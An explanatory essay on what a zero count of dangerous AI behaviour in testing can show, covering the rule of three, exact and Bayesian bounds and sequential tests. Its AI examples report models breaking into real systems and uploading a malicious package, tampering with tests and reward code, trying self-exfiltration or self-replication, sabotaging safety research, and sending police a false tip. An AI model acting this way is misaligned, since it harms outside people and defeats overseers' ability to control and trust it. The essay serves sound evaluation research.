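# What can be concluded when a dangerous AI behaviour is never observed in testing

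## The question a zero count raises

Before an AI developer releases a new model, and often afterwards, testers run it on a large number of tasks and search the records for dangerous behaviour. They find no cases of some of the behaviours that worry them most, or only two or three in a very large number of runs, and the developer reports that it never or almost never saw the behaviour. How much we can conclude from such a report is a statistical question that predates AI. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defines the general problem as estimating the probability of an event that could conceivably happen but has not yet occurred in the available data. Doctors face this problem whenever a new drug or operation has so far produced no serious complications.

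If a tester runs a model 10,000 times on programming tasks and never sees it interfere with the software that scores its work, what can the tester conclude? The evidence isn't enough to show that the model never does this, although that is the natural thing to say.

An episode is one run of a model on one task or conversation, and it counts as one trial. The scenario is the task description or starting situation. Testers often run many episodes from the same scenario, so 10,000 episodes might come from 10,000 scenarios or from 100 scenarios run 100 times each. An occurrence is an episode in which the behaviour took place, and a zero count means that the testers recorded no occurrences. The tester wants to know the occurrence rate, p, which is the unknown probability that an episode drawn in a stated way contains the behaviour.

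The words "drawn in a stated way" matter because a model has no single occurrence rate. As Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the measured rate depends on how testers provoke, score and sample the behaviour, as well as on the model. Rates measured in different ways can be far apart. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) found seven such runs. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise that recreated elements of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The 481 million transcripts covered all sorts of tasks, and very few of those tasks gave the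 model an opportunity to break into a system.

### Reward tampering and self-exfiltration

Reward tampering can occur in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring conduct more likely. The score is called the reward. A model can sometimes fool the training process to earn rewards without completing the assigned task, which is how Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what developers call reward hacking. Reward tampering is the narrower case in which the model changes the mechanism that computes the reward. For example, a model asked to speed up a slow program might rewrite the timer instead. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function itself from tampering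 with the information that goes into it.

Real models have done things of this kind. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes models that tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Anyone counting such cases first has to decide what qualifies. For example, a model that looks up the expected answers and copies them has cheated without changing the scoring code. As Kaur notes, a judge who also flags borderline cases will find a higher rate in the same model, so a tester can come closer to zero just by narrowing the definition.

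A model self-exfiltrates when it tries to copy its own weights to a place its developer does not control, whether or not it succeeds. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the files containing them and enough hardware can run the model. Developers worry about a successful attempt because they could not monitor or switch off a copy running on someone else's machines. A risk report that Anthropic published in April 2026 on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of six named pathways to serious harm.

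### Frequency and probability

Ten rolls of an ordinary die produce no six about 16% of the time. The observed frequency of sixes is then 0/10, but nobody concludes that the die has no six, because anyone can look at its faces. The tester with 10,000 episodes cannot inspect the AI in this way and has only the test results.

If episodes are independent, a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance (the figure Kaur gives) of showing no harm in 10,000 episodes. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Seeing no harm in 10,000 episodes is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher, but very poor evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower.

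The comparison with dice fits because language models mostly don't respond to the same prompt in the same way every time. They produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Each chosen token affects the probabilities of later ones, so an answer that happens to begin with "Sure" tends to go on differently from one that begins with "Sorry". When the model also runs commands and reads the results, such differences can build up over hundreds of steps.

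The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software should always take the most likely token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran each prompt in a set 100 times at each of several temperatures and counted unsafe responses, such as answers to requests the model should have refused. Unsafe responses made up about 5.5% of the total at temperature zero and about 7.6% at temperature one. Broadwater takes the failures at zero as a sign that responses still vary randomly even at cautious settings. That may be right, but the 5.5% figure pools all the prompts, so it could also come from a few that fail every time.

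In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed query produces the behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. For many queries it was above zero but small, often less than 1%. The model refused some requests for dangerous instructions nearly every time but occasionally gave a useful answer. A tester who tried such a request once, or even ten times, would probably have recorded only refusals.

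A zero count depends partly on chance, both in which scenarios the tester chose and in what the model did in each. Suppose the tester runs 100 episodes from each of 100 scenarios. One model tampers with its reward in an average of one episode per 10,000, whatever the scenario. Another averages one such episode per 100 in a single scenario and never tampers in the other 99. Both models have the same occurrence rate over this set, and each has about a 37% chance of producing a zero count.

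### Four readings of "we never saw it"

When a developer writes "we never saw it", readers may take this to mean that the model cannot produce the dangerous behaviour, that it never would, that it does so less often than some stated rate, or that it did not do so in these tests. Readers easily confuse these claims.

A zero count from ordinary episodes is little evidence about whether a model can do something dangerous, because a model that has the skill and almost never uses it will produce a zero count nearly as reliably as a model without the skill. Kaur argues more generally that a clean benchmark, however many prompts it contains, is almost no evidence about whether any method of elicitation could get a model to produce a harmful output. Testers who want to know about ability have to make the model try. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that an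 openly available model, given the goal of replicating, broke into another machine, copied model weights there and ran them in 9 of the 47 runs where it did not refuse. That is evidence of ability, but not of how often a model would attempt this unasked. Repeated failure under such instructions would be some evidence of inability, provided the same methods succeed on a model known to have the skill.

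Saying that the model never *would* do it means that the occurrence rate is exactly zero. No number of clean episodes can establish this, because a low enough nonzero rate could have produced the same record, though a single occurrence would refute it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes this point to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death, since a complication that is absent from the series may still happen. Defending "never would" requires other grounds, such as an understanding of what causes the behaviour and why this model lacks that cause.

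Researchers also use "never" to describe a baseline, the model or condition with which they compare the one under study, but there an exact zero matters less. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 training environments that they knew to be open to cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model stole credentials, attacked outside infrastructure and showed a willingness to tamper with its own reward function. Their baseline was the same model before this training, and it "never" carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They tentatively conclude from this contrast that reward hacking during training is a plausible cause of such attacks. The evidence for that conclusion would be just as good if the baseline model had attacked once in several thousand episodes, so long as the trained model attacked far more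 often. Anthropic describes the comparison more cautiously, writing that neither the earlier version nor several public models showed "the same degree" of misaligned behaviour.

A count of zero can support the claim that the behaviour is *rarer than some stated rate*. Ten thousand episodes without the behaviour are strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000. A common rule of thumb sets the upper limit that the tester can defend at three divided by the number of episodes, which here is about 3 in 10,000. Readers can judge whether that limit is low enough, but they need to know how many episodes there were, and developers often leave that out. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

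That leaves the modest claim that the model did not do it *in these tests*. This describes the test record and involves no inference about rates, but it can still be false if the behaviour occurred where nobody looked or went unrecognised. Anthropic gives a fairly careful example, specifying where it looked and how. After the break-ins, it ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In those that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, software that isolates a model from outside systems, it "found no examples" of a model breaking out to reach resources it was not supposed to reach.

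Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and disclosed three incidents. That search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and a fourth incident came to light there some weeks later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. METR similarly warns, in its list of known cases, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

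The tester with 10,000 clean episodes can therefore say that the checks recorded no reward tampering on these programming scenarios, and that this result would be surprising if the rate on such tasks were much above 3 in 10,000. This limit may not carry over to real use, since users bring tasks that the tester did not think of.

### Why a very small rate can matter

Even a rate as low as three in 10,000 can matter if people run the model often enough. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day. The table below compares a test of 10,000 episodes with a million episodes of use, on the generous assumption that the behaviour occurs at the same rate in both.

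| Occurrence rate | Chance of a zero count in 10,000 test episodes | Average number of occurrences in 1 million episodes of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.0% | 1 |

A model that misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 episodes on average will most likely show no misbehaviour in the test, then misbehave about ten times in its first million episodes of use. This can happen even when the tester is honest, the test is well built and the model behaves the same way in use, simply because the model runs far more episodes in use than in the test.

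Whether ten occurrences in a million are too many depends on how much harm each one does. Ten clumsy sentences are negligible, but a single successful self-exfiltration might be more than anyone can accept, since the developer has no way to call the copy back. Most cases fall somewhere in between, and the harm often falls on people who had nothing to do with the test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that during an automated run in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

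The most serious of the break-ins that Anthropic described also happened in a single run. Claude Mythos 5, told to solve a security exercise, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release auditing.

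## The rule of three and exact upper bounds

The limit of 3 in 10,000 comes from ruling out occurrence rates that would make a zero count too unlikely. Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would produce a zero count less than 5% of the time, and the upper bound is the highest rate they do not reject.

### Deriving the bound

Assume that each episode contains the behaviour with probability p and that the episodes are independent, so what happens in one doesn't change the chances in another. One episode is clean with probability 1 − p. Two episodes are both clean with probability (1 − p)², and N episodes are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability shrinks as p grows, and at the upper bound it equals exactly 5%:

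(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking the Nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so N × p is about 2.996 and p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The three comes from the choice of 5%.

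| Clean episodes (N) | Exact upper bound | Rule of three (3/N) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% |

The approximation always comes out slightly too high, which is the cautious direction, and beyond a hundred episodes or so the difference hardly matters.

The margin-of-error formula that most people learn first does not work when the behaviour is never observed. It is the observed frequency f plus or minus 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/N). When f is zero, the margin is also zero, so a tester using the formula would report a rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, even after three episodes. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency doctors, warns that the common approximate methods cannot be applied when a study finds no adverse events, and adds that researchers who find none often report no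 interval.

Kaur applies the exact bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test set in Kaur's review, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. Kaur points out that laboratories already have everything they need to report such figures.

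*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for automated AI evaluation, reports exact upper limits. One of its checks looked for false alarms among 20 components in a control condition and found none, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. Because this was below the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, the result was labelled "SAFETY CONFIRMED". A finer breakdown, with no false alarms in 54 cases, has a limit of 5.4%. The paper notes that this does not mean the evaluator has no false positives. The label also depends heavily on the tolerance. A limit of 13.9% still allows for a false alarm on about one component in seven, and the same 20 clean results would not have met a tolerance of 10%.

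### Other confidence levels and small counts

A tester who wants more than 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the derivation with a smaller number. The constant three then becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%. Establishing the same bound with 99% confidence therefore takes about 50% more clean episodes than with 95%.

These bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact probability of each possible count and works for any number of occurrences. The two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, and its upper limit after a zero count is about 3.69/N. After 10,000 episodes without the behaviour, one analyst could therefore correctly report a 95% upper limit of 0.030% (one-sided) and another 0.037% (two-sided). The one-sided version makes more sense for a tester who only wants to know how high the rate could be.

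When testers find a few cases, the upper bound is the rate at which they would see that many or fewer only 5% of the time. After one occurrence, the bound is the rate at which the chance of no occurrences plus the chance of exactly one equals 5%. No simple formula gives this rate, but a computer can find it immediately. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), who study rare drug reactions, extend the rule of three to such counts.

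| Occurrences recorded | Approximate upper bound | Bound for 10,000 episodes | Episodes needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/N | 0.030% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/N | 0.047% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/N | 0.063% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/N | 0.078% | 77,500 |

Observing the behaviour once rules out the claim that the model would never do it, but raises the upper bound by only a little more than half. One case in 10,000 episodes is stronger evidence that the behaviour is rare than none in 5,000, because the upper bound is lower (0.047% against 0.06%).

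Anthropic found seven break-ins in its 481 million transcripts. If the search caught every case, the upper bound on the rate is about 13.1/N, or roughly 2.7 in 100 million.

### What the 95% refers to

In "an upper bound of 0.03% at 95% confidence", the 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that the rate is below 0.03%.

If a model's true rate is 5 in 10,000 and a tester repeats a 10,000-episode test many times, about 4% of the tests will record no occurrences or just one. The bound from those tests will be 3 or 4.7 in 10,000, which is below the true rate. The other 96% will record at least two occurrences and give a bound of 6.3 in 10,000 or higher, which is correct. Whatever the true rate is, the method gives a bound that is too low in at most 5% of tests. For a model with a true rate of 2 in 10,000, the bound is never too low, because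 even a test with no occurrences gives a bound of 3 in 10,000.

But that guarantee covers all the tests together, including those that find something. Among the clean tests, which are the ones the tester wants to know about, the bound can be wrong much more often. Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 models for 10,000 episodes each. Of these, 990 tamper with their reward in 4 of every 10,000 episodes on average, and the other ten never do. About 18 of the 990 will test clean by luck, and all ten harmless models will test clean too. Each of these 28 clean records gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, but for 18 of them the true rate is higher. The guarantee still holds, because the bound is wrong for only 18 of the 1,000 models. But the probability that a model with a clean record has a rate below the bound is only about 36%, not 95%.

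Cook explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* that frequentist statistics, the approach that produces confidence bounds, treats the true rate as a fixed unknown number, so a tester using it cannot say that the rate is "probably" in some range. To say that, the tester needs a view about which rates were plausible before the test, and Bayesian versions of the rule include one.

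### From medicine to AI

"If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, made the rule well known. Louis had published a short note on the same problem two years earlier. Hanley and Lippman-Hand had in mind cases such as a surgeon whose record is still perfect, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that has never had a fatality.

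*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* retells an example about contrast agents, which make parts of the body show up better on a scan. An agent that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had such a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's. If the two agents were equally risky, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time. The report therefore gives doctors little reason to think the new agent is safer. They would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction just to bring the upper bound down to the old agent's known rate.

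In 1995, when keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, Eypasch and colleagues introduced surgeons to the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that killed the patient or led to the loss of a limb. Across the series, the upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%. One of the reports had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues judged such statements premature or even irresponsible when they rest on a single series.

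They also warn against treating a high upper bound as evidence of high risk. The series with a bound of 12 in 100 was small, and its surgeons were not necessarily more dangerous than others. The same caution applies to AI models. If one developer reports a bound of 1% and another a bound of 0.01%, the second may simply have run a hundred times as many episodes.

*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions the same problem in reliability engineering and safety certification, where people monitor large numbers of components and often see no failures. The simplest estimate, the observed frequency, would give every failure that hasn't happened yet a probability of zero, which makes it a poor basis for deciding which precautions to pay for.

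### How many clean episodes are enough

Zero occurrences in 10,000 episodes are consistent with a rate as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a million episodes of use would contain 300 occurrences on average. This is the worst case that the test does not rule out, and the real number may be far lower or even zero. Iwasaki and Yoshida similarly explain the rule to doctors by saying that after a side effect has failed to appear in one group of patients, three cases in another group of the same size would still be quite possible.

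A developer can also start from the number of occurrences it is willing to accept. Suppose it expects M episodes of use and wants to be 95% confident that they will contain fewer than one occurrence on average. The upper bound on the occurrence rate then has to be below 1/M. A test of N episodes with no occurrences gives an upper bound of about 3/N, so the developer needs about 3M such episodes. For a model that answers a billion queries a day, covering a single day would take three billion test queries.

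Even this is a fairly weak standard, because an average of one occurrence means the chance of at least one is about 63%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the chance of *any* occurrence is at most 5% needs about 58M clean episodes. No developer can test on that scale before release. When a single occurrence would be a disaster and the model will run very often, counting clean episodes cannot provide enough assurance, so the developer needs another kind of evidence or a safeguard that limits the damage.

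The same equation gives the number of tests needed to observe a rare behaviour. The BMJ notes on its blog that if a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 1,000 patients, researchers must study 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. For AI tests, Kaur reports that to keep the chance of missing the behaviour below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1 in 100, 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000, and 299,572 if it is 1 in 100,000. The public test sets that Kaur reviewed had at most 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first of these rates but far too few for the other two.

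### Absence as a claim to test

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) treats the absence of a capability as a claim that the tester has to prove. Here p is the rate at which the model succeeds when the tester has it attempt something dangerous. The tester first chooses a safety threshold, p₀, and may conclude that p is below p₀ only if the results would be too surprising otherwise. This is a one-sided hypothesis test whose starting assumption is that the model is not safe enough.

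That starting assumption changes the outcome when a test is too small. Most scientific studies start by assuming there is no effect, so a study with too little data usually ends with "we found nothing", which people easily take as reassurance. Under Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's approach, a test with too little data is inconclusive. If the threshold is 1%, for example, 100 trials without the behaviour aren't enough, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce that result 37% of the time.

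Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were underpowered. These evaluations reported that a model lacked some dangerous capability, but had too few trials to support that conclusion at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name the evaluations or give their sizes, so it is hard to tell how far short they fell. The finding fits Kaur's figures, which show how quickly the required number of trials grows once the threshold drops below 1%.

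A test can also fail a safe model. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the tester runs 30,000 episodes, passing the model only if the behaviour never occurs. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the threshold, still has about a 26% chance of failing. A longer test that allows a few occurrences reduces this risk. With 63,000 episodes and up to two occurrences allowed, the same model passes about 97% of the time, while a model right at the threshold still passes only 5% of the time.

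The tester has to choose between these plans before starting. Suppose the tester runs 30,000 episodes, finds one occurrence, and only then decides to continue to 47,400, the number a plan allowing one occurrence requires. A model exactly at the threshold then has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to about 7.6%. More extensions would raise it further. Readers of a published result usually can't tell whether a test was extended in this way.

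Sequential testing lets the tester check the results along the way without this problem, because the stopping rule accounts for the repeated looks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test. The tester picks two rates to compare, for example an unacceptable 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable 1 in 10,000. After every episode the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at the acceptable rate divided by their probability at the unacceptable rate. A clean episode multiplies the ratio by about 1.0009, and an occurrence divides it by ten. The test ends in a pass once the ratio rises above an upper limit, and in a fail once it drops below a lower one.

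If the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a model at the unacceptable rate and a 10% risk of failing one at the comfortable rate, the upper limit is 18. A run without any occurrence reaches it after about 3,210 episodes. A fixed-length test with similar error rates would take about 4,740 episodes and allow one occurrence. The saving isn't guaranteed, because a single occurrence partway through raises the total to about 5,770. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is absent. This is useful when each trial is a long and expensive task, but ruling out a rate ten times lower still takes about ten times as many episodes.

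### Results without a denominator

All these calculations require knowing N and what it counts. In Cook's example, a proofreader has found no typos. After 200 clean pages, the proofreader can say that fewer than 1.5% of pages contain a typo. After 200 clean sentences, the proofreader can say only that fewer than 1.5% of sentences contain one, which is a much weaker result.

Something similar could happen with AI agents. Suppose each of the tester's 10,000 episodes consists of 50 steps. The tester could then report 500,000 clean steps and an upper bound of 6 in a million, which looks much more impressive than 3 in 10,000. But that bound is per step, and an episode has 50 chances to go wrong. Multiplying by 50 gives the same bound per episode as before, 3 in 10,000.

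Kaur found a case of mixed units in the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The card describes a test with 328 prompts, four of which led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompt is the unit, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Users receive responses, so the rate per response is what matters to them, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures.

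Sometimes a reader can't calculate an upper bound because the report doesn't give the number of runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that external testers checked whether two unreleased versions of the model would try to compromise AI safety research while working as research agents. There were "no instances" of this in the tests where nothing prompted it, but the card does not say how many runs there were. The upper bound would be about 3% for 100 runs and about 0.03% for 10,000. With only 100 runs, a model that sabotages one research task in 50 could easily have passed.

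The missing numbers also make it hard to compare models. In another test, the external testers had each model continue work in which earlier steps had already begun to compromise the research. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 100 cases per model, this gap could easily be due to chance, while with 1,000 it almost certainly would not be.

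Anthropic does advise readers to interpret the zero cautiously. It notes that the testers tried only a limited number of scenarios, that the model may have recognised the tests as tests, and that it might compromise research "extremely rarely". If Anthropic had given the number of runs, readers could have judged how rare the behaviour would have to be to go unobserved. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic reports about 2,300 investigations per model for its own automated audit. If a behaviour had appeared in none of them and the investigations were independent, a reader could have calculated an upper bound of about 0.13% on its rate.

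## Prior beliefs and what a zero count adds

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible each possible occurrence rate seemed before the test. The analyst then reduces the weight of every rate that made the test results unlikely, and the resulting distribution is the posterior. After 10,000 episodes without the behaviour, a rate of 1 in 1,000 loses almost all of its weight, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 keeps most of it.

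### Beta priors

Analysts often choose a prior from the beta family because the update then needs only addition. A Beta(a, b) prior gives each rate p a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and has a mean of a/(a + b). After r occurrences in N episodes, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + N − r). A zero count therefore turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a, b + N). The prior works like imaginary earlier data, in which the behaviour occurred in a out of a + b episodes.

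Three members of the family are commonly considered neutral. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives extra weight to rates near 0 and near 1. The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), contains no imaginary data. It is named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, although Harold Jeffreys had derived it in a book eight months earlier (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015, *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*).

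The table shows what each prior implies after 10,000 clean episodes. The true rate has a 95% probability of being below the 95% point.

| Prior | Posterior | Mean rate | 95% point | Chance that the next 10,000 episodes are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 10,001) | 1 in 10,000 (1/N) | 3 in 10,000 (3/N) | 50% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 10,000.5) | 0.5 in 10,000 (0.5/N) | 1.92 in 10,000 (1.92/N) | 71% |
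| Beta(0, 0) | Beta(0, 10,000) | none | none | none |

The uniform prior gives the same 3/N upper bound as the rule of three, and an analyst who accepts that prior can say that the rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% probability. The Jeffreys prior gives a mean rate half as high as the uniform prior does from the same record.

Beta(0, 0) gives no usable answer. Its posterior density near zero is proportional to 1/p, so the range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 has about the same weight as the range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million, and as each tenfold range below that. These ranges continue toward zero without end, so their total weight is infinite. An analyst can avoid this by setting a to a tiny positive number instead of zero, but can then make the 95% point as low as desired by choosing a smaller value.

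Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt in a benchmark its own beta prior. After every answer, they update that prompt's distribution and then choose the prompt whose next answer should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two benchmarks of agent tasks, this took 43–44% fewer runs than dividing the runs evenly among prompts. It saved few runs on 100 harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all of them consistently.

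Giving each prompt its own prior can greatly raise the estimated rate of harmful answers when none have been observed. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each and gets no harmful answers. With one uniform prior for a rate that all the prompts share, the posterior mean is about 1 in 1,000. With a separate uniform prior for each prompt, it is 1 in 12, both for each prompt and for the average across the set. Using separate priors in effect assumes, before any testing, that the average rate is nearly certain to be close to 50%, and ten runs per prompt are too few to outweigh that assumption.

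### The chance of another clean run

A developer often cares less about the rate itself than about whether the behaviour will occur in the next M episodes. To find the chance that it won't, the analyst averages (1 − p)^M over the posterior. For the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the result is close to

(N/(N + M))^a

When M equals N, this is (1/2)^a, which gives the 50% and 71% in the table. After 10,000 clean test episodes, the chance that the behaviour never occurs in a million episodes of use is about 1% under the uniform prior and 10% under the Jeffreys prior.

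The uniform prior also gives the chance of each possible count. In the next 10,000 episodes there is a 50% chance of no occurrences, 25% of one, 12.5% of two, and half as much for each further occurrence. The chance of three or fewer is just under 94%, so a 95% limit must allow four. Some writers have taken the 3 in the rule of three as an upper limit on future events, which Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) call incorrect in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. The rule limits the rate, and the number of events varies by chance even when the rate is known.

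Engineers faced these limits long before anyone tested language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. They also asked what an observer could conclude from a period of testing without failure. With a flat prior on the failure rate, software that has run for a given time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. An observer would therefore need to have seen a billion failure-free hours, about 114,000 years on a single computer, to have even odds of a billion more.

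Littlewood and Strigini also worked backwards to find what someone would have to believe before the test. Suppose the software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer already gave the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the test raised that to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who believes in a million-hour system after so short a test must have believed in it before the test began.

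Their examples slightly understate what the test can show. Another prior that satisfies their equation, with *b* = 1 and *a* just above 0.1003, starts at 25% and also ends at 50%. An observer with this prior thought it quite possible that the software would fail within hours, so the test ruled out more. But 1,000 hours of testing can't distinguish software that fails every 100,000 hours from software that fails every ten million, so the observer still depends on the prior for that.

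A developer might try to justify a strong prior by pointing to its record with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced a sufficiently reliable system in each of n projects. Starting from a uniform prior on the method's success rate, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last eight models were all safe enough, that is 90%. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that someone has verified that all eight were safe.

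In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected that many people had cited their earlier work as showing that nobody could demonstrate a failure probability below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. They had meant only that each kind of evidence has some limit, which depends on the system and the budget. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible by 2011, but they thought this moved the doubt elsewhere, for example to whether the software that judges the test results can be trusted.

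### Using what is already known

An analyst with relevant experience can choose a prior that reflects it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback do this for the new contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. They use the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, as the prior mean for the new one. They also suppose that a doctor is 95% sure the new agent's risk is below 0.75%, five times the old agent's. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both judgements. After the 167 patients, the mean risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% point to 0.11%, far below the rule of three's upper limit of 1.8%.

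This change is surprisingly large for such weak evidence, and it comes from the shape of the prior. Because *a* is only 0.042, the curve gives about a two-in-three chance that the risk is below one in a million. A doctor could make those two judgements without believing that. A second curve, roughly Beta(0.225, 150), fits the same two judgements but gives a posterior mean of 0.07%, three times the first curve's. An analyst who builds a prior from a few judgements should also check what it implies about very low rates, because a zero count does little to correct that part of the prior.

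Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. She was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 had correctly tested negative. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder, which depends on three numbers: how common the disorder is (about 1 in 250,000 births), how often the test detects it (99.9%), and how often the test gives a positive result for a healthy baby. The only direct evidence for the third number was the count of zero false positives among the earlier babies.

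| False-positive rate used | Source of the rate | Probability that Casey has the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Observed frequency | 100% |
| 2.3 in 10,000 | Rule of three | Just under 2% |
| 0.7 in 10,000 | Mean of the posterior | 5.3% |

The posterior in the last row came from a Beta(1, 999) prior, which Winkler and colleagues chose after consulting medical experts. The rule of three seems cautious because it allows for a fairly high error rate in the test, but a higher error rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of illness. Using the rule of three instead of the posterior mean therefore makes the baby's illness look about a third as likely. Winkler and colleagues argue that an analyst should be candid about each input and save any caution for the decision.

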